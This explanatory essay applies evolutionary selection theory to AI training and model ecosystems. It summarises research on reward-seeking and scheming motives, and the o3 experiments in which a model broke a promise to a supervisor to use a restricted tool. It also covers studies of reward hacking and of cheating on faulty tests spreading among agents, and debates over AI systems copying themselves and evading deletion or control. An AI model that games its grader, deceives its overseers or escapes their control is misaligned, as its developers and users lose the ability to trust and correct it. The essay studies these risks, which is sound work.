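The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model trained by reward won't necessarily come to pursue reward, a view he summed up as "reward is not the optimization target". Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model, and the model need not represent it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) borrows Turner's example of a computation that reaches for rubbish whenever some comes into view. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, training will strengthen this computation, even though it doesn't represent reward.

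Training selects for high reward, but this doesn't imply that it favours robots that pursue reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects just as strongly for putting rubbish into the bin, and we can't tell from the selection argument alone which of the two the robot will pursue.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may already reason about what would earn a high score. Reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to rewarded actions. Turner has since accepted this, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that mainly pursues reward.

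### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris try to cover both possibilities with one principle. They treat a model's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions in some contexts. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to those actions, and a pattern is selected when its influence grows. Their principle is that we should expect to find patterns whose behaviour causes them to be selected.

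Some of these patterns are motives. In this framework, a motive for X makes a model more likely to take actions that it expects to lead to X. The definition is deliberately broad and includes even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code. The term describes how a model's actions depend on its situation, and doesn't imply that part of the network contains a desire.

Mallen and Shlegeris judge how well a motive would do by drawing a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a model is learning to write code. Its actions affect how many tests the code passes and how highly a second network, called a reward model, rates it. The reward is the sum of these two scores. It determines how much influence the patterns that produced the actions will have once the company deploys the model, and that influence has further effects on the world.

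We can then place a motive's aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase the motive's influence. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and rejects correct code. Code written to be correct earns nine points, while code written to pass every test earns ten, so training favours the motive to pass every test.

Whether training reinforces a motive can also depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a log file records each reward, and the model is motivated to raise the recorded number. If it can do this only by passing tests, training will reinforce the motive, because passing tests also raises the real reward. If it could edit the record directly, doing so would not reinforce the motive, because the training algorithm would still use the original reward.

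Three kinds of motive do as well as possible on this graph:

| Motive | What it aims at | Why training favours it | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking, which includes reward-seeking | Influence itself, or a close cause of it such as reward | The aim brings selection with it | Probably continues to follow whatever is rewarded locally |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that influence would serve | Gaining influence is a means to the goal | Seeks power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
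| A patchwork of narrow drives, or "kludge" | Many things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Together the drives produce the rewarded actions | Depends on the drives |

In the ideal case, all three produce the same behaviour during training. In Sober's terms, there is selection for the rewarded behaviour and selection of whichever motives produce it, just as there was selection of the green balls in the toy. If reward depends only on behaviour, a model that writes good code because it pursues reward gets the same reward as one that writes the same code out of many small habits.

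The motive the developers intended is missing from the table because it does as well as the others only if the reward matches their intentions exactly. Developers can bring the reward closer to their intentions by repairing the faulty test. They can also change the instructions during training to match what the reward favours, so that following instructions no longer lowers the model's reward.

### Starting tendencies

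If several motives do equally well, something else must determine which one an AI system ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayes's rule, where the result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. If narrow drives are 100 times as likely as reward-seeking before reinforcement learning, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 20, narrow drives are still five times as likely afterwards.

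The most important starting tendencies today come from learning to predict text, which leaves models with many human habits. A single general motive, such as reward-seeking, may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives, but narrow drives require less reasoning, so they act faster. Some people expect scheming because many different long-term goals would lead to it, but their number is weak evidence unless training is about equally likely to arrive at each goal.

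Starting tendencies also matter because models don't try every possible behaviour during training. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward. They therefore treat fitness as "a crucial but not overriding factor". This is a sensible reply to the objection about limited exploration, but it makes their model harder to test, because if the fittest motive doesn't appear, one can always attribute this to unmeasured starting tendencies.

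### Motives that earn the same reward

A second objection is that the result may depend on the path training takes. An AI that is penalised a few times early on for a crude trick might never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible and accept that their model would then be of little use for predicting motives.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that the result of training depends on the starting point even in a very simple case. Their model mixes several fixed patterns of behaviour, and training changes only how often each one is used. With enough training, the frequency of any pattern that earns less reward than the best falls towards zero. Among patterns tied for best, those that were more common at the start increase their lead over the others.

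For example, suppose a model at first fails in 90 per cent of attempts, which earn no reward. A motive to help the user controls 7 per cent of attempts and a motive to score well controls the other 3 per cent, and all of these earn a reward of 1. By the time the model fails in only 1 per cent of attempts, the motive to help controls about 96.4 per cent and the motive to score well 2.6 per cent. Under the replicator equation for natural selection, two equally fit types keep the same ratio, so the shares would have been 69.3 and 29.7 per cent.

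The difference arises because the update formula multiplies each pattern's advantage by its probability. Both motives earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage over the average, but this kind of training strengthens the more common one more at each step.

These figures assume very small steps and exact averages. Geodesic simulated training with limited numbers of attempts, starting with two equally good actions that the model was equally likely to take. The model often ended up favouring one of them, depending on which it had happened to try early on. This resembles genetic drift, except that an early lead tends to grow. Geodesic warns that such calculations don't prove that large language models behave this way.

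Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They first trained it to imitate two characters equally often. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused to answer those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Then they trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. It soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. When the researchers used B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob.

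The reward did not favour refusing B questions, but refusal came along with Alice, much as red blood came along with haemoglobin. The general result also held in three other models, one with 27 billion parameters. It held too when the two characters were distinguished by the language they reasoned in, English or Chinese, instead of by their names.

In another experiment, the questions were dated. Training the model on questions from 2025 improved its answers to those questions, but it still did badly on questions from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions did not improve its answers to 2027 questions. The researchers had built these patterns into the models beforehand, so the experiments show that reinforcement learning can select between existing patterns. They do not show that ordinary models contain such clearly separated patterns.

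### Reflection

A third objection is that a capable model may reflect on its own aims and revise them. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that long reasoning could lead to preferences very different from those selection favoured, especially if many copies of a model share memory and build on one another's notes. In May 2026, Mallen said that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motives. He pointed out that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour.

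If a model's motives keep developing while it is in use, behavioural selection during training explains only the motives it had when training ended. Selection may explain more about current models, which tend to lose track of what they are doing over very long tasks and so have less chance to develop stable aims of their own.

### When reward-seeking emerges

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when reasoning about reward should displace habits that earn reward without such reasoning. With only one kind of task, reward-seeking can displace these habits in two ways. It may earn more from the start, provided the habits don't improve too quickly, or it may start out earning the same amount and improve faster.

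Training on a variety of tasks further favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about what earns a high score can be useful in many of them. Suppose strengthening reward-seeking on one task also strengthens it 5 per cent as much on every other task. With 100 tasks, the total strengthening on each task is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six times what training on that task alone would produce. Training on unrelated tasks does less to strengthen a habit such as a particular way of sorting lists.

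In simulations, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to win, as long as it had an average advantage in skill and carried over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills. Even a very rare tendency could win with enough different tasks. Each tenfold cut in its starting probability raised the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task through one kind of attempt never helps with the other kind. It also ignores any penalty for long reasoning. *Physics of RL* presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis to test on real language models.

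Behaviour in training can't reveal reward-seeking as long as the reward favours what the developers want. To tell which trait mattered in Sober's toy, we could paint some of the large balls green. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something similar to language models by separating what the grader rewards from what other people want. (The grader is whatever scores the model's output.)

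Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and company leaders who want another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

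The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
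|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more dishonest or more honest than the early one, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. In 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and company leaders, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. So it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

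To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, each version sided most strongly with the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less.

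This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. But it comes from one training run, and the researchers did not vary how diverse the tasks were, so it doesn't test the main prediction of *Physics of RL*. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal. A patchwork that includes a drive to satisfy graders in coding tasks might also score highly on this measure.

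Reward hacking is even weaker evidence of motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, notes that a model can hack its rewards out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that became frequent reward hackers without becoming harmful more generally. Their behaviour was consistent with a motive to appear successful, but also with habits confined to tasks like those in training.

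### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet most people don't organise their lives around having as many children as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this to argue that AI systems won't end up with the goals companies train them to have, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, begins with squirrels. A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter, but it needn't understand winter or reproduction. Selection could produce an urge to hide nuts much more easily than a brain that could plan how to leave descendants. Similarly, our ancestors acquired a taste for sugar rather than a desire for nutrition. Sweet food was usually good for them, so the difference hardly mattered until people invented junk food. Soares said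 on the podcast Clearer Thinking that, for similar reasons, AI models' present helpfulness probably won't carry over to the future.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also favours whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour now. They suggest, for example, that language models have acquired something like an urge to flatter users, because flattery often earned approval in training. They argue that a very capable AI with many such urges would pursue strange ends and destroy humanity as a side effect. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, they expect a patchwork whose parts fit the training conditions but not the conditions such an AI could create for itself.

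Skinner had noticed the same general weakness in natural selection, which he wrote prepares an organism "only for a future that resembles the selecting past" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*). He thought learning by reinforcement partly corrected this, because it can adjust behaviour during an animal's life.

Critics of the comparison start from this difference between evolution and learning. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes two algorithms. When a computer learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm chooses the moves and the outer one, usually gradient descent, edits the inner one. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one, but the brain also learns, which a finished Pac-Man program may not do.

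*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares how often brains and natural selection make updates. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the balance of genes once. Apart from what culture passes on, everything the brain learned is lost at death. Natural selection could therefore influence what people want only indirectly, through genes that affect how brains learn. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce the model's behaviour, and can do so again as soon as that behaviour goes wrong.

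Pope was mainly answering the claim that AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly, as human abilities did once culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned. He argues that developers would repeat that history only if they built a learner whose objective ignores human values, gave it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that shapes it, and left it unsupervised. He also denies that people's indifference to spreading their genes is evidence about the values of AI models, because he thinks it arose for reasons that don't apply to AI training.

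The criticism is a sound objection to using human evolution to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. But human evolution still supports the weaker claim that selection for something need not produce a creature that wants it. One example is enough to establish this claim, and the experiment with Alice and Bob provides a second, from reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation for squirrels also fits language models less well. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter before they could understand it, whereas a language model already has some concept of helpfulness when reinforcement learning begins, so training could in principle strengthen a motive to be helpful directly. But the model also has concepts of reward and approval, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the training data often fit "be helpful" and "get people to say you were helpful" equally well.

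*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose the trait they want, inspect the results and can change their criterion, and natural selection does none of these things. Breeding can still go wrong, as when a breeder keeps the hens that lay the most eggs and ends up with a flock of hens that bully each other.

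## What is being selected when AI models and agents compete?

Training changes one model at a time. Once developers release models, people also choose between them, and some models gain far more users and descendants than others. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, have several parts that people can copy separately. So when one agent displaces another, it isn't obvious what has been selected.

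### The candidates

| Candidate | Copying | Variation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Someone downloads the file or runs it on more machines | Further training, or merging with other weights | Everyone deletes the file or stops running it |
| A model family | None, although the family grows when developers adapt its members | Families differ in size, ability and licence | Nobody runs or adapts its members any longer |
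| A shared component, such as a tool or a set of training data | Developers reuse it in other systems | Developers edit it | Developers replace it |
| A stored memory or persona | A person or an agent passes the text to another agent | Someone rewrites the text | Someone deletes the text, or no agent reads it |
| A company | Rare, although rivals imitate its methods | Companies differ in methods and aims | Bankruptcy or takeover |

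In Hull's terms, the weights are a replicator and the working agent is usually the interactor, because users judge what its weights, instructions and tools do together. A model family resembles a clade, which can grow or die out but can't reproduce. Selection among companies works mostly through unequal survival and growth, as it does among the firms Alchian described.

One of these candidates can persist after another disappears. If a company publishes a model's weights and then goes bankrupt, thousands of people may keep running the model. If a company withdraws a model but trains the next one on the same data, the data outlast the weights.

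### Family trees of models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which ones developers had made from others. Developers often made a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. One family started with an IBM language model that had 18 "children". Only two of these had children, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

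The researchers compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, so there is something like heredity. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose each trait has a 10 per cent chance of changing at random. A child then shares about 90 per cent of its parent's traits, but two siblings share only about 81 per cent, because either of them may have changed. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if their traits tend to change in the same direction.

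The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases of inheritance, and the task changed in 23 per cent. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the terms of the original licence. Descendants of multilingual models tended to list only English.

Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But changes between parent and child belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. They show that developers alter licences, not that models with permissive licences leave more descendants. To measure selection, researchers would have to compare the number of descendants left by models with different licences.

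The labels are also a poor substitute for genes. About 30 per cent of the derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some sibling models may look alike only because the same software wrote their documentation.

### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems and tend to make them selfish. AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and people copy some more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. By "selfish" Hendrycks meant behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, an AI system that a company relies on so heavily that switching it off would be costly will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off.

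Hendrycks expected competition to make this worse. A company that supervises its agents less can work faster, and its rivals may have to do the same to survive. An agent told never to break the law also has fewer options than one told not to get caught. In animals, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where others return the favour. Hendrycks thought neither kinship nor reciprocity would protect people from AI systems much more capable than themselves.

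Lewontin's conditions imply only that a population will change, not that it will become more selfish. If customers abandon systems that deceive them, honest systems will spread. The argument therefore depends on which traits competition between companies rewards.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, with small, unplanned changes. AI development is some way from these cases. Engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide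 which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, which they define by human control of reproduction. Many breeds of dog are meek because people killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding. These breeds met Lewontin's conditions and became less aggressive. When domestic animals escape and choose their own mates, they "go feral", and blind selection takes over again. By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI weapons for deadliness, much as some breeders selected dogs for fighting.

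Boudry and Friederich point to aviation to show that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punish carelessness. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its engineers understand it poorly. But they note that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity, although some crops, such as certain potatoes, unexpectedly became poisonous. The potatoes show the risk of this approach, since breeders can control which plants reproduce without controlling every trait those plants pass on.

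A capable AI system might also work out which traits its developers were selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that deceived its developers to protect itself would already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but a model could acquire such a motive during training, before anyone chose between finished models, and Boudry and Friederich don't rule out this kind of danger. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

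### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

Tierra, a program the biologist Tom Ray wrote more than 30 years ago, shows what an ecosystem scenario can lead to. Small self-copying programs competed in it for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped part of the copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts then evolved resistance, and Ray had not programmed either behaviour.

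Müller and his co-authors doubt that AI will stay in the breeder scenario. Selecting cows for milk doesn't help them escape from the farm, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or evade their control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a dangerous system needn't be cleverer than people, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

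They also argue that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose AI agents are copying themselves across the internet, and one in 1,000 is a variant that is harder to delete. Each run of a clean-up program deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of the variant ones. After the first run, the variant makes up about 5 per cent of the survivors. If both types copy themselves equally fast between runs, its share reaches 71 per cent after the second and 99 per cent after the third.

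### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry replied in a commentary in the same journal, *PNAS*, and wrote a longer version for his website. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs now play far better than the best humans but haven't become harder to control. However, chess programs are a weak test, because skill at chess doesn't help a program deceive anyone or copy itself to another computer.

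Boudry also disputes that publishing weights creates an ecosystem. Anyone can copy and modify published weights, so users, hobbyists and criminals all do some of the selecting. He compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a common plan. Some people may select AI models for harmful traits, such as the ability to keep people scrolling, but he would blame the harm on human aims rather than blind evolution.

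In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. For example, 10,000 tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, but a model that customers give a million tasks a day will fail about ten times daily.

Müller and his co-authors added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They accepted that these abilities did not evolve by selection, but thought the abilities could allow an ecosystem to form. They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm.

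Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precaution can also do harm, as when countries reject nuclear power and people die from air pollution. He also denied that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more descendants if it fools birds, but he thinks a released model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, because if flattery keeps customers paying, a company has a reason to keep the flattering model and train its successor the same way.

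### Who controls copying?

Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and want to prevent AI agents from replicating in the wild. They disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of reproduction. Boudry is right that people still make most decisions about which models to train and release. But he also thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone wants them to.

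He expects an arms race if that happens, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This precedent is reassuring only while AI systems need people to supply electricity and repair machines, because a parasite that kills its last host also dies. AI systems that no longer needed people would be more like competitors for the same resources, which may gain when a rival disappears.

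An agent that copies itself once has not yet founded a lineage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can make new copies or start new agents by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- It can change these things, for instance by rewriting its own code.
- Something makes some variants more successful than others, such as rewards, sales or the ability to avoid deletion.
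- It has access to outside resources, such as rented computers.

They want developers to keep records of descent for prompts and memories as well as for weights, and to forbid agents from acquiring computers on their own. Tracking weights alone isn't enough, because agents with identical weights could still form competing lineages if they passed on different memories.

### Rewarding agents or rewarding teams

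Even when people stay in control, how they measure success determines the level at which selection acts. Suppose four coding agents share a computer for testing their work, and each finishes 10 tasks a day. If one agent reserves the computer for itself, it finishes 12 tasks and the others finish 9 each, so the team's total falls from 40 to 39. If all four do this, each finishes only 9. As with the laying hens, choosing the best individuals favours reserving the computer, while choosing the best teams works against it.

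Reinforcement learning works similarly. If each agent's reward is its own output, hogging adds 2 to the reward whatever the other agents do, so training strengthens the habit. This happens even if all four agents have the same weights, because the algorithm compares actions, not models. If each agent's reward is the team's total, hogging lowers the reward by 1, and training weakens the habit.

Ardi Tampuu and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2017 with two networks that learned to play the video game Pong. When a player gained a point for getting the ball past its opponent, the networks learned to compete. They learned to keep the ball in play when both lost a point if either missed.

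Selection works differently when a company chooses between finished models. If it tests each model in a team of four copies, and the hogging model's copies average 9 tasks each while the considerate model's average 10, the company will prefer the considerate model even if it looks only at individual scores. In kin selection terms, relatedness within each team is 1, so a model that harms its teammates harms only its own copies.

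A drawback of team rewards is that an idle agent receives the same reward as its hard-working teammates. If chance makes each agent's daily output vary by about 3 tasks, the total for four independent agents varies by about 6, so a drop of 1 task is hard to detect. Training then takes many more attempts to identify which actions helped the team.

### Cheating by example

A habit can also spread through a group of agents without any selection among them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct solution would fail. The agent could submit honest code or report the fault, but was told not to write code just to pass the test.

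In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11 per cent of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent cheated three rounds later. Of those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

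That comparison alone can't prove that neighbours were the cause, since some problems may have made every agent nearby more likely to cheat. So Vaid also controlled what agents saw. Including one cheat labelled "accepted" in a record of teammates' work, rather than none, raised the share of agents that cheated from 9 to 86 per cent for one model and from 17 to 58 per cent for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

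No agent in the networks died out or multiplied because it cheated, and all of them had the same fixed weights. If we apply the Price equation to the agents, each has one successor, itself, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise in cheating. We could instead treat the method of cheating as the thing that multiplies, like a rumour. It then gains copies, but the agents that adopt it are no fitter than the others.

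This difference affects which remedies work. Replacing the cheating agents with fresh copies of honest ones would achieve little, because the new agents would have the same weights and see the same neighbours. Changing what the agents saw worked better. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent rather than 30 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds. Rejecting cheats was less effective. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

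Vaid also tested whether the habit persisted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the notes passed on little of the habit. Selection could still act on cheating if a company gave new agents the memories of agents whose work had passed the tests, but only if those memories transmitted the habit better than the notes did.

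### A joint human–AI individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Paul Rainey (2023) suggests that a person and an AI system could together become a unit of selection. He argues that this requires children to inherit the interactions between people and AI devices that affect people's survival and reproduction. Children already resemble their parents genetically, so parents would only have to copy the algorithms from their own devices to their children's. Customs or laws could impose this arrangement from outside, much as researchers imposed a life cycle on the bacteria that formed mats.

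Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other more, the two could function as one individual, with selection acting on the whole. This would be another major evolutionary transition, like the merger of ancient microbes into complex cells.

Selection could act on such pairs only if the pairs themselves met Lewontin's conditions. Suppose one family's assistant gives better medical advice, so more of the family's children survive, and each child receives a copy of that assistant. Good advice would then spread along with the family's genes.

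Present technology doesn't work like this. A company can update millions of assistants in one night, erasing inherited differences between them. Also, a human generation lasts more than 20 years, and few people keep the same software for that long. Personal memories might be easier to inherit than weights, since a new model can read an old model's notes.

The two partners would also need to share a reproductive fate. If an assistant can spread to other households whether or not its owners have children, selection can favour assistants that win new customers at their owners' expense. Selection would favour assistants that help families raise children only if children got their assistants almost entirely from their parents.
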